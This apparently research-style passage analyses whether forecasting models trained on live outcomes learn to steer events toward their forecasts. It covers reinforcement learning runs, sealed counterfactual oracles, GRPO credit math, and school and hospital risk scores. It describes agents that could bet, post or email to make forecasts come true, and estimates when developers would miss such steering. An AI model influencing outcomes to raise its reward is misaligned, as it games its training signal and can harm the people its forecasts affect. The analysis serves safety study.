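At the top of the sealed range, one scored rollout in the whole run would be in an influenceable episode. If the model tries to steer in one rollout in a thousand, as in the earlier example, about one run in a thousand would contain a steering attempt that could work. Steering is therefore very unlikely to explain the improvement in FutureWorld's models.

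Publishing forecasts makes influence more plausible, but most published forecasts don't reach anyone who could affect the outcome. In FutureWorld, such a person would have about a day to find the forecast and act on it. They would have more time if the question stayed open for months or if a popular website displayed it prominently. The upper figure of 20% for r assumes a well-known forecaster whose output journalists and market participants follow closely. At that figure, with the same steering rate as before, a run of FutureWorld's size would contain at most about 0.4 steering rollouts in influenceable episodes.

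If an agent can post messages, send emails or place bets, it doesn't have to wait for the right person to find its forecast. It could write to a company's press office about the word on which it has forecast Yes. It could also change some outcomes directly. For example, if the question is whether a thinly traded contract will close above 60 cents, the agent may be able to push the price above that by buying the contract. The table therefore gives a higher c for these agents. At the top of the range and with the same steering rate, a run would contain about three steering rollouts with a working path to the outcome.

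However, the steering rate probably differs between the designs. A model that can only search and state a probability has to do something unusual to steer, while one that posts as part of its job may steer by accident. An agent that publicly explains each forecast to get feedback would produce potentially influential text in almost every rollout, so π might be closer to 100% than to 0.1%, though δ could still be tiny for most posts.

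### Sealing forecasts

AI safety researchers have proposed removing a model's incentive to influence outcomes by keeping each training forecast unread until its outcome is known. When people read a forecast, act on it and then reward the model because it came true, training rewards self-fulfilling forecasts. Keeping the forecast unread prevents this, because the reward then depends only on how well the forecast matched what would have happened anyway.

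The drawback is that nobody can use a hidden forecast before the event. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle avoids this by separating the forecasts that people use from those on which the system learns. After the oracle answers a question, a random process decides whether to hide the answer from everyone until after the event. The trainer scores the answer against the outcome only if it was hidden. The oracle has no advance information about which answers will be hidden. Its answer affects its reward only when nobody reads it before the event, so its best strategy is to forecast what will happen if nobody does.

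Training only on hidden forecasts reduces the amount of training data. If FutureWorld hid its forecasts on one question in ten and let people use the rest, it would have about 32 scored questions a day instead of 322, and collecting the same 2,570 would take 80 days instead of eight. The trainer would also have to hide all four rollouts on a question, because if people read one and reacted to it, the model would have influenced the outcome used to score the other three.

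The forecasts that people do see can also be less accurate. For example, a road might have an 80% chance of a traffic jam if nobody reads the forecast. If the oracle answers 80% and drivers who see it choose other routes, the chance might fall to 40%. The oracle would have correctly answered the question it was trained on, but drivers wanted to know the chance of a jam after people had seen the forecast.

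A more speculative objection is that a very capable model could work out that self-fulfilling forecasts are possible even if it never encountered one in training. Sealing doesn't prevent this, but it means training hasn't rewarded the model for acting on the idea. The model might still generalize to steering outcomes once people read its output, which is also the remaining risk for models trained on resolved questions.

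Sealing hides an agent's final probability, but not what the agent does with its tools before then. An agent with web access has already sent queries, and if it can also fill in forms, post comments or place trades, it can influence the outcome before it gives a forecast. In 2026, AI developers reported several cases in which agents acted on live outside systems during tests, so an agent may be able to do more than the tools its developer meant to provide would allow.

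A developer could close this gap by giving the agent a copy of the web saved before the rollout begins. The agent could then run any number of searches without a query leaving the developer's servers. The copy would have to be large enough to contain the pages the agent needs, and it wouldn't include news published after it was saved. For questions that resolve the next day, missing a few hours of news might make the forecasts noticeably worse.

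In a sealed design, nobody can use a forecast before the event resolves, including the developer's own staff and the people who paid for the training. A trading firm, for example, might keep its model's forecasts from the public but bet on them before the events resolve. If those bets move the prices the model is forecasting, the forecasts have influenced the outcomes they predict.

### How four rollouts share credit for one outcome

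When a rollout influences its outcome, training may not credit it for doing so. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewards based only on outcomes give weak guidance about which intermediate actions helped. On live questions, when one rollout influences the outcome, it also changes the rewards of the other rollouts that share that outcome.

The calculation is simplest for a single rollout with a fixed baseline. If it forecasts p, its reward is −(1 − p)² when the event happens and −p² when it doesn't. The difference between the two is

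−(1 − p)² + p² = 2p − 1

Steering that raises the chance of a Yes by δ therefore changes the expected reward by

δ(2p − 1)

With a forecast of 0.9 and a δ of 0.05, the gain is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. With a forecast of 0.5 the gain is zero, and below 0.5, making a Yes more likely lowers the rollout's expected reward. This matters for mention markets, where drawing attention to a word probably makes people more likely to say it. With the same δ, a rollout that drew attention to a word while forecasting only a 20% chance would lower its expected reward by 0.03.

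GRPO compares each rollout with the average of its group. If the event happens instead of not happening, the rollout's reward changes by 2p − 1 and the group's average reward changes by 2p̄ − 1, where p̄ is the group's mean forecast. Subtracting one from the other leaves 2(p − p̄), so steering changes the rollout's expected advantage by

2δ(p − p̄)

Suppose four rollouts forecast 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and the first also steers. The mean forecast is 0.675, so the first rollout's advantage rises by 2 × 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.675) = 0.0225. This is a little over half of the 0.04 it would gain alone, because GRPO compares it with the other three rollouts, whose rewards the event also improves.

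If one of the rollouts that forecast 0.6 does the steering instead, the advantage of the rollout that forecast 0.9 still rises by 0.0225. The steering rollout's advantage falls by 0.0075, because its forecast is below the group's mean. The formula includes each rollout's forecast but not which rollout steered, so the update can reward a rollout that did nothing to influence the event and penalize the one that changed the outcome.

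Over many questions, steering can still gain an advantage if it tends to accompany high forecasts. A rollout that steers and forecasts 0.9 benefits from its influence every time, while one that forecasts 0.9 without steering benefits only when another rollout in its group steers. If one rollout in a thousand steers, that happens on about 0.3% of questions, so the average difference between the two is close to the full 0.0225, although random outcomes make it hard to detect.

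Steering may raise the reward without becoming more common. If the event has a 60% chance without steering, the forecast of 0.9 is overconfident and its average advantage is −0.0675. Steering raises the chance to 65% and the average advantage to −0.045. Because the advantage is still negative, training would make the rollout less likely, but more slowly than without steering.

If all four forecasts are the same, a rollout gains nothing by steering. This may happen often in FutureWorld because its search tool can find prediction-market prices, and rollouts that find the same price are likely to give similar forecasts. If the forecasts were 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, the rollout that forecast 0.72 would gain only 0.0015 by steering.

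The standard version of GRPO changes this by dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation. When three rollouts agree and the fourth gives a higher forecast, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73 if the event happens and −1.73 if it doesn't. This is true whether it forecasts 0.9 or 0.61 against the others' 0.6, so a δ of 0.05 raises its expected advantage by about 0.17 in both cases. Without the division, a forecast of 0.61 would gain 0.00075. The original GRPO, which Han and colleagues cite as their method, includes this division.

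The division magnifies the effect of steering and the random part of the advantage by the same factor, so it doesn't make steering easier to tell from luck on a particular question. But it changes how training treats overconfidence. With a 60% chance of a Yes, the forecast of 0.9 now has a positive average advantage, 0.6 × 1.73 − 0.4 × 1.73 = 0.35, and steering raises that average to 0.52. Training would make this rollout more likely in both cases, along with any steering text it contains.

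The amount of credit also depends on how often the model forecasts the same question. In *AlphaBet* (2026), a model forecasts each question on several dates and is trained to maximize the total reward. The questions have already resolved, and the paper proves that, under its assumptions, maximizing this reward also produces the best possible forecasts. On live questions, however, influence at the first date would also affect the rewards for all the later forecasts. If the model forecasts 0.9 on four dates and its first rollout raises the chance of a Yes by 5 percentage points, the expected total reward rises by 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 before the trainer subtracts a baseline.

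## Retraining on outcomes after deployment: school and hospital risk scores

A dropout score or a sepsis alert is useful only if somebody reads it and acts before the event, so nobody can seal these forecasts as a trainer can in a live training run. When the developer later retrains the model on the outcomes, the new training data contain the effects of its earlier forecasts. The share of episodes in which the model can influence the outcome, ρ, can therefore approach one.

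An episode here is one student or one patient, usually with a single forecast. People often use these forecasts to prevent what the model predicts, so δ needs a sign. It is positive when a forecast moves the outcome toward the prediction and negative when it moves the outcome away.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023. The system estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 facts such as test scores, attendance, race and family income. Twice a year, schools received a list of their students with a green, yellow or red prediction next to each name, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023).

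*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines almost a decade of these predictions. School administrators could see them on a state website, and high-school counselors used them mainly to decide which incoming ninth-graders to look at first. The department recommended starting with the high-risk students but didn't require it. It also kept no systematic record of what schools did in response, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, so nobody can trace whether a score led to tutoring and the tutoring to a diploma.

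The scores sorted students by risk. About 97% of students with a low-risk label graduated on time, compared with 83% of those with a moderate-risk label and fewer than 70% of those with a high-risk label. Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the labels themselves affected graduation. The department set a cutoff of 0.785 and allowed a margin of error of about 0.03, so students who scored below roughly 0.755 got the high-risk label. A student at 0.754 is practically the same as one at 0.756, but only the first gets priority for help, so any jump in graduation rates at that line is probably due to the label.

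The comparison included only students whose scores were within 0.01 of a cutoff between risk levels, in districts that had logged on at least once a year. Among 1,888 students near the cutoff between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to +11.6, so the label may have helped a lot, done nothing or done slight harm. Near the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.1. Doubling the width of the window reduced the 4.8-point estimate to 2.4 points.

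A second test also found no clear effect. If DEWS had influenced graduation, a model that used its scores and labels along with the facts about each student might predict graduation better than a model that used only the facts. The two models had the same squared error, 0.052. This is weak evidence because the facts almost entirely determine the scores, so the scores add little information.

Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomized trial in 73 Midwestern schools, about half of which adopted an early warning system. After a year, the schools with the system had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades.

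DEWS consistently underestimated students' chances of graduating. Its warnings would cause errors in this direction if they prevented dropouts, but the errors were much larger than an effect of about five points could explain. In groups of which 80% graduated, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students had scores closer to 0.6, which were too low by about 45 and 20 points. Most of the error must therefore have come from the model.

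### How many students the scores could have affected

About two-thirds of districts logged on at least once a year between 2018 and 2021. Larger districts did so more often, so the share of students in districts that logged on was probably higher, but a login doesn't prove that anyone read the whole list. This reference assumes that ρ was between 50% and 85%. This includes students labeled low-risk, since a different label could have brought them help. With about 65,000 students in each grade, that is 32,000 to 55,000 influenceable episodes per grade per year, whereas one FutureWorld model had at most one influenceable episode.

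The best estimate of δ for a high-risk label is −4.8 points, with an interval from −11.6 to +2.0. It is negative because the label marks a student as at risk of not graduating, and the student then becomes more likely to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues call this kind of warning a self-negating prophecy.

About 11% of students, or 7,150 per grade, got the high-risk label. If two-thirds of them were in schools that used the system, and those students all responded like the ones near the cutoff, the label produced about 230 extra graduates per year. The confidence interval runs from 95 fewer to 550 more. This calculation is original to this reference, and it applies an estimate from students near the cutoff to students with much lower scores, who may need more help than a counselor can offer.

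The effect reached the training data slowly. Each year the department trained a new model for every grade on the five most recent cohorts with known graduation outcomes. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on students who had been in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16. The first available scores are from 2013–14, so three of the five cohorts had gone through high school with scores. If the label raised graduation by 4.8 points in two-thirds of cases, it raised the graduation rate of high-risk students in the training data by about 0.6 × 0.67 × 4.8 = 1.9 points.

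The new model would then rate similar students as being at slightly lower risk, and a few would lose the high-risk label and the help that came with it. This is a drawback of retraining on the system's own results, but it happens because the forecasts follow the outcomes, not because the model is learning to make its predictions come true.

### Hospital models that learn from the patients they helped

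Hospitals get their outcomes in hours or days, so they can retrain much sooner than schools can. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this retraining using the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems in Boston and New York. One of their models predicted whether a patient would die after admission to intensive care.

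The researchers divided the records into ten periods of equal length. They trained the model on the first period and simulated its use in the second. Among the patients whom the model had correctly flagged as likely to die, they changed a fixed share of the recorded deaths to survivals, as if doctors had acted on the warnings and saved those patients. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the cycle. They call the share of changed deaths the effective intervention rate and tried values from 5% to 75%. These rates are assumptions, because nobody measured how often doctors follow such a warning or how often it saves someone.

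Even at the lowest rate, 5%, one retraining lowered the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, from 0.44 to 0.27. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 die, that drop would mean about 650 false alarms instead of 500. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, specificity was 0.48 at the 5% rate and 0.41 at 50%, compared with 0.60 without any intervention. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as one would expect from records in which patients who looked likely to die survived.

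The paper later appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), models in the published version lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining.

By this reference's reasoning, part of the lost specificity may come from assumed neglect rather than from successful treatment. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that doctors neglect some patients whom the model calls safe, so they changed the outcome from survival to death for 1% of correct low-risk predictions. With 100 deaths per 1,000 patients and a specificity of 0.44, this adds about four deaths, while an intervention rate of 5% removes four or five. The added deaths are among patients who looked healthy, and because the threshold has to catch 90% of recorded deaths, the retrained model must flag more patients who look like them.

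A successful model can also change the data used to train another model. In a second simulation, a hospital first used a model that predicts kidney injury and then developed one that predicts death. The training data for the death model contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 followed a kidney injury. At an intervention rate of 50%, preventing kidney injuries removed 185 of those deaths, and the death model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. The death model had never made a forecast about those patients, so its own influence did not contribute to the drop.

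Vaid and colleagues tried two repairs: recording whether staff had acted on each prediction, and dropping the patients for whom they had. Neither fully restored specificity in the retraining simulation. Both also require a hospital to know when a prediction changed a decision. Without that information, a developer may mistake a successful warning for a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in sepsis patients within six hours. If doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone and the blood pressure holds, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that an update to correct this apparent error may remove a useful signal.

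### When a bad prognosis comes true

A forecast can also reduce the care a patient gets. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a medical center that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer, so it treats only those with the best predicted chance of surviving six months. The model gives a poor prognosis to patients with fast-growing tumors, which are more deadly, and the center stops treating them. But these tumors also respond better to radiation, so the center now withholds radiotherapy from patients it would have helped while giving it to patients it doesn't help.

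In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumors survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumors, 40 survive with it and 20 without. The model's accuracy is measured by the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the AUC is 0.60. After the center starts using the model, patients with fast-growing tumors no longer get radiotherapy, so 20 more die, and the AUC rises to 0.71.

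Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting with two groups of patients, where the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. In a numerical experiment over a range of plausible treatment effects, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC. The experiment shows that such cases don't require extreme assumptions, but it used no patient data and so can't show how common they are. Doctors already have prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer that are intended to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that is expected to be futile.

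A calibration check would at first reveal the problem in the example. The model gave patients with fast-growing tumors a 40% chance of survival, but after deployment only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes. Either the treatment decisions stayed the same or they changed only where treatment makes no difference. But retraining hides the problem. The new model forecasts 20%, the center still withholds treatment, and 20% survive, so the model is now perfectly calibrated but just as harmful. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly shows, in more general terms, that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from them.

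Whether a forecast fulfills or defeats itself depends on what people do with it and whether that helps.

| Forecast | Response | Effect on the patient | Sign of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | More of a treatment that helps | Bad outcome less likely | Negative |
| High risk | Less of a treatment that helps | Bad outcome more likely | Positive |
| Low risk | Less of a treatment that helps | Bad outcome more likely | Negative |
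| Low risk | Less of a treatment that does harm | Bad outcome less likely | Positive |

The neglected patients in the simulation by Vaid and colleagues belong in the third row, and the radiotherapy patients in the second. A positive δ doesn't always mean harm. In the last row, the forecast comes true because the patient was better off without the treatment.

### Estimates for hospitals

If hospital staff see a score for every patient while treatment can still change, almost every episode is influenceable. This reference puts ρ at 80% to 100% for such systems, which allows for scores that arrive too late or that nobody opens. Far fewer patients trigger an alert. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites an evaluation in which the Epic Sepsis Model, used by many US hospitals, sent alerts for 18% of hospitalizations and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The missed patients also count toward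 ρ, because an alert might have changed their treatment.

δ is harder to estimate. The intervention rates in the mortality simulation apply only to patients who would have died, so they need converting. With a death rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 0.44, the model flags about 59% of patients, and about 15% of those flagged would die. An intervention rate of 5% then lowers a flagged patient's risk by about 0.8 percentage points, and a rate of 50% lowers it by about 8.

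Studies of hospital readmission provide a rough comparison. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* cites a meta-analysis in which efforts to prevent readmission reduced it by an average of 18%. For a patient with a 30% risk, that would be a reduction of 5.4 percentage points. This is the effect of the help patients received, not of the forecast, since some patients would have received the same help without a model and some doctors ignore the model's advice.

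This reference therefore assumes that δ is between 0 and −8 points for a warning that leads to treatment. For forecasts that lead doctors to withhold an effective treatment, δ is positive and could be larger in magnitude, since a strict protocol gives doctors little room to disagree. It was +20 points in the invented radiotherapy example. A hospital could measure δ directly by randomly choosing which caregivers see the model's predictions and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether a model is safe to deploy.

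### Why retraining gives no credit for influence

Ordinary retraining does not teach these models to steer, even over tens of thousands of episodes they could influence. When a model's influence on outcomes improves its score, the updates do not strengthen that influence as a result. The radiotherapy model still steers by the definition used here, because its forecasts make themselves come true.

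The reason is in Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arise once people use the model. The deployed loss, which they call performative risk, is the average loss of the model on its own data:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

θ appears twice in this formula, so a small change to the model affects the loss in two ways. The forecasts fit the existing records better or worse, and the records themselves change because people respond to different forecasts. The full gradient is the sum of the two parts. Supervised retraining takes a table of finished records and calculates only the first, because nothing in the table says what would have happened under a different forecast.

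Their simplest example has one parameter. An event would have a chance of ½ + μ if nobody made a forecast. The model forecasts ½ + θ, which changes the chance to ½ + μ + εθ. ε measures how strongly the event follows the forecast. (The full example also includes a mirror-image group of cases, which gives the same result.) The expected Brier score, as a loss, is

L(θ) = ¼ + θ² − 2θ(μ + εθ)

and its slope is

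2(θ − μ − εθ) − 2εθ

The first term compares the forecast with the current chance of the event. It is zero at θ = μ/(1 − ε), where the forecast is right. The second term, −2εθ, comes from the forecast's effect on the event. The full slope, including both terms, is zero at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

With μ = 0.10 and ε = 0.25, a model trained before deployment forecasts 60%. Once people respond to that forecast, the event happens 62.5% of the time, so the retrained model forecasts 62.5%. The chance then rises to 63.1%, and after a few more rounds of retraining, the forecast and the chance both settle at 63.3%.

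| Model | Forecast | Chance of the event | Deployed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any retraining | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Where retraining settles | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Lowest deployed loss | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

The model with the lowest loss forecasts 70% for an event that happens 65% of the time. The exaggeration makes the event more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the error raises it. Ordinary retraining would remove this exaggeration. If a developer started with this model, the next version would forecast 65%, the one after that 63.8%, and later versions would again approach 63.3%.

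The table also shows why rising accuracy is poor evidence that a model has learned to steer outcomes. Between the first row and the second, the model's influence helped make the event more likely and lower the loss, but each update only moved the forecast to match the latest records.

When warnings work, ε is negative. With ε = −0.25 and the same μ, retraining settles at 58% instead of 60%. The point where it settles is a poor measure of how much the model changed outcomes. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the effect of deploying a model from the effect of replacing it with a retrained version. Once retraining has settled, replacing the model has close to zero effect, though the effect of deploying it may still be large.

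Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and the data change little enough when the model changes, but that it can fail to converge otherwise. A strict treatment threshold can violate the second condition. Suppose patients of a certain type have a 40% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and the hospital treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. The first model predicts 40%, so the hospital treats them and 10% have the bad outcome. The next model therefore predicts 10%, the hospital stops treating them, and the risk returns to 40%. If each new model learns only from the latest records, this cycle continues indefinitely, and the forecasts are wrong in every round even though they strongly influence the outcomes.

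### What the missing part would reward

Under the Brier score, the second part of the gradient for a forecast p is (1 − 2p) times the change in the event's probability per unit of forecast. The factor 2p − 1 determines how much a single rollout gains from steering a live question, and its sign is reversed here because the gradient is of a loss. This part of the gradient rewards pushing an event toward whichever result the model already forecasts as more likely.

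In a school, using the model with the lowest possible loss would affect students unevenly. Suppose, with figures invented for this reference, that for every 10 points a student's forecast falls, extra help raises their chance of graduating by 2.5 points. Retraining settles on a forecast of 70% for one student and 40% for another. The model with the lowest possible loss would forecast 66.7% for the first student, and this exaggerated warning would bring more help, raising their chance to 70.8%. It would forecast 41.7% for the second, which would reduce the help and lower their chance to 39.6%. The second student gets a milder warning because they are more likely than not to drop out, and less help makes that outcome easier to predict.

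Ordinary retraining has neither effect. It can still hurt the second student, because the model learns from earlier successes to predict a lower risk, but it doesn't train the model to favor outcomes that are easier to predict.

### Sampled forecasts and live comparisons

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues note that one can recast any problem of this kind as reinforcement learning or as a contextual bandit, in which a learner picks an action for each case and observes only the reward for that action. Recasting the problem this way restores the second part.

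A hospital's system could sample its forecasts, sometimes showing staff 63.3% and sometimes 70% for comparable patients with the chances in the table. Each forecast's reward is the negative of its Brier score on that patient's outcome. A supervised learner looks at the patients with a forecast of 70%, finds that the event happened to 65% of them and lowers the forecast. A policy-gradient learner with the same records compares average rewards, which are −0.2300 for forecasts of 70% and −0.2322 for forecasts of 63.3%, so on average it makes the 70% forecast more likely.

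The policy-gradient learner's update is the average of

reward × (slope of the log-probability of the sampled forecast)

and each reward comes from an outcome that the sampled forecast has already affected. This works only if the forecasts vary between similar cases and each is scored on the outcome that followed it. DEWS met neither condition. Each year's model gave identical students identical scores, and the department fitted it to past cohorts by supervised learning.

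A developer can also restore the second part by comparing whole models, even if each trains in the ordinary way. A hospital might run two versions on different wards for a year and keep the more accurate one. Each version's accuracy reflects its effect on its own patients, so the hospital is comparing deployed losses. This resembles the slower outer loop in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

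Such a comparison needs more patients to detect a smaller influence. To distinguish the forecasts of 63.3% and 70% by two standard errors, a hospital would need about 43,000 patients per version, by this reference's calculation. In the radiotherapy example, fewer than 200 per version would be enough. If one ward treated everyone and the other followed the model, the AUC would be 0.60 in the first ward and 0.71 in the second. A hospital that selected for accuracy would therefore choose to follow the model, even though more patients would die under that policy.

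A hospital might also discard a model that helps patients. Suppose a complication affects 60 of 100 high-risk patients and 40 of 100 low-risk patients, and a model identifies the two groups correctly. Its AUC is 0.60. If doctors use its warnings to prevent 20 of the high-risk group's cases, both groups have 40 cases and the AUC falls to 0.50, no better than chance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that hospitals may withdraw useful models for this reason. They also found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, which could encourage hospitals to select models this way.

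But this kind of selection has few chances to work. A system that produces one new model per year, as DEWS did for each grade, offers about ten choices in a decade, and each cohort's graduation results take four years to arrive. A hospital that tests many versions on outcomes from the same week could make as many choices in a few months. The versions would also have to differ in how they influence people, not just in how well they fit the records.

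## How many steering samples a learner needs: a worked calculation

Whether a policy-gradient learner picks up steering within one training run on live outcomes depends on how often it steers at the start, how much steering raises its score, and how much of the score is luck. The model below gives the learner only two possible actions, so the calculations can be done by hand. The model and any calculations without a cited source are original to this report.

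### A learner with two actions

In each episode, the learner produces one rollout, in which it either steers or doesn't. The forecast is the same in both cases, and steering raises the expected reward by Δ. With a forecast of 0.9 and an effect size of 5 percentage points, Δ is 0.04, as in the earlier example of a live question. One adjustable number, x, determines the steering rate π. It is the logarithm of the odds of steering:

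x = ln(π / (1 − π))

If the learner steers in one rollout in a thousand, the odds are 1 to 999 and x is −6.9. If it steers in half of them, x is 0.

After each rollout, the update changes x by the product of the step size η, the rollout's advantage and the slope of the log-probability of the action taken. That slope is 1 − π for a steering rollout and −π for any other. If the baseline is the learner's current average reward, the average advantage is (1 − π)Δ with steering and −πΔ without it. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives the average change in x per rollout:

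η[π(1 − π)²Δ + (1 − π)π²Δ] = ηΔπ(1 − π)

*Small steps no more* (2025), a theoretical paper on learners of this kind, uses the same expression. Its learner keeps a separate number for each action. One number rises while the other falls, so the odds change twice as fast, which would halve all the counts below.

While steering is rare, each steering sample raises x by about ηΔ, and the other samples barely change it. Suppose η is 0.25, which makes ηΔ 0.01. Each steering sample then raises the odds of steering by about 1%. Going from 1:999 to even odds is a 999-fold increase, which takes ln(999)/0.01, or about 690 steering samples. Each sample raises the odds by less once steering is common, which adds another 100.

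The exact counts come from an integral. Since π changes by π(1 − π) per unit of x, it grows by ηΔπ²(1 − π)² per rollout. The number of rollouts it takes to get from π0 to one half is therefore

(1/ηΔ) × ∫ dπ / [π²(1 − π)²] = [1/π0 − 1/(1 − π0) + 2 ln((1 − π0)/π0)] / (ηΔ)

For a small π0, this is roughly 1/(ηΔπ0). Only a share π of the rollouts steer, so the number of steering samples comes from the same integral with an extra factor of π:

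[2 − 1/(1 − π0) + ln((1 − π0)/π0)] / (ηΔ) ≈ (1 + ln(1/π0)) / (ηΔ)

With π0 = 0.001 and ηΔ = 0.01, the learner needs about 790 steering samples and 101,000 rollouts.

| Steering rate reached | Steering samples so far | Rollouts so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 70 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 230 | 90,000 |
| 10% | 480 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 790 | 101,000 |

The steering rate takes half of the run to double from 0.1% to 0.2%. The later rise from 10% to 50% takes only about 1,300 rollouts. A developer who inspected the model after 90,000 rollouts would find steering in 1% of rollouts and might conclude that it wasn't a problem.

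A lower starting rate increases the number of rollouts far more than the number of steering samples. If π0 were 0.0001, the learner would need about 1,020 steering samples instead of 790, but more than a million rollouts. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that this long wait can occur. In some problems, the learner is still missing at least nine-tenths of the possible gain after a time proportional to 1/π0. In their simulations with ten actions, the best action started at 2% or 3%, and its probability stayed low for a long time before it became the dominant choice.

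All of these rollouts have to be in influenceable episodes. If only 1% of episodes are influenceable, the learner needs about 10 million rollouts in total. This is true whether it steers only in those episodes, since the other 99% then have no effect on x, or steers everywhere without penalty, since the average gain is then a hundredth of 0.04. FutureWorld's estimated 10,300 scored rollouts per model are about a thousandth of that number. At the top of the range assumed earlier for agents that can post or transact, a run of FutureWorld's size would have 3,100 rollouts in influenceable episodes. Steering would have to start at about 4% to reach one half within those 3,100.

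The least well-supported number in the calculation is η, the strength with which one rollout changes the odds of similar behavior, because its value of 0.25 is an assumption. It is different from the learning rate that a developer sets. A developer could measure η by applying the update from a single steering rollout and comparing the probability of the steering text before and after. If η were ten times as large, both counts would be a tenth as large.

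The calculation also assumes that Δ stays constant, that luck averages out and that the learner has nothing else to learn. The last two assumptions matter most.

### How many samples it takes to rise above luck

*Small steps no more* proves that a learner of this kind almost surely ends up choosing the action with the highest average reward, whatever its constant step size. In the two-action model, the learner would therefore eventually choose steering for any positive Δ. But the theorem applies to endless training, and in a finite run, randomness in the outcomes can hide a small gain.

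Suppose an event has a chance q without steering and q + δ with it. Over n steering samples on different questions, the share of events that happen varies by about √(q(1 − q)/n) through luck alone, which is one standard error. For δ to be k standard errors clear of zero, the learner needs about

n = k²q(1 − q)/δ²

With q = 0.5 and k = 2, the learner needs 25 steering samples for an effect of 20 percentage points, 400 for 5 points and 10,000 for 1 point. The formula assumes the learner already has an accurate estimate of q, which is reasonable when nearly all of its rollouts don't steer.

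A policy-gradient learner updates after each sample rather than after collecting 400, so luck affects its steering rate. A steering rollout that forecasts 0.9 scores −0.01 if the event happens and −0.81 if it doesn't, about 0.4 above or below the average. With η = 0.25, each result moves x up or down by about 0.1, while the benefit of steering raises it by only 0.01 on average. After n steering samples, the benefit has added 0.01n and luck has added or subtracted about 0.1√n. The two are equal after 100 samples, and the benefit is twice as large after 400. A different step size or forecast would scale both by the same factor, so these sample counts depend only on q and δ.

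After 100 steering samples, x has risen by 1, give or take 1. In about two-thirds of runs, the steering rate is then between its starting value of 0.1% and 0.7%. Bad luck has a more lasting effect than good luck, because a learner that steers less often gets fewer chances to correct the error. If x is treated as a continuous random walk, the chance that the steering rate ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is about 1% for an effect of 5 points and about 40% for an effect of 1 point.

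Luck can also make a few phrases common even if they have no effect on outcomes. If a trained model writes passages that look like attempts to influence readers, that alone doesn't show that training rewarded it for influencing them.

Larger steps reduce the number of samples needed but make the result less predictable. If η were 25, the two-action learner would need about eight steering samples on average to reach one half. But a single unlucky sample would lower x by about 10, making steering some 22,000 times less likely. *Small steps no more* shows this problem in simulations. With four actions and step sizes of 1 or 10, all ten runs soon settled on the best action. With a step size of 100, one run out of ten was still stuck on a worse action after a million steps, and with a step size of 1,000, three were.

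*Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies graders that sometimes accept wrong answers and reject right ones, and gives a simple test for whether this noise slows learning or reverses it. The test takes the share of right answers that get the reward and subtracts the share of wrong answers that do. If the difference is positive, noise mainly slows learning, but if it is negative, wrong answers become dominant. The equivalent for steering is how often a steering rollout beats the baseline minus how often an ordinary one does. With a confident Yes forecast in the earlier example, this is 65% minus 60%, which is δ. So steering grows whenever δ is positive, but only on average.

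### Levy's experiment with random answers

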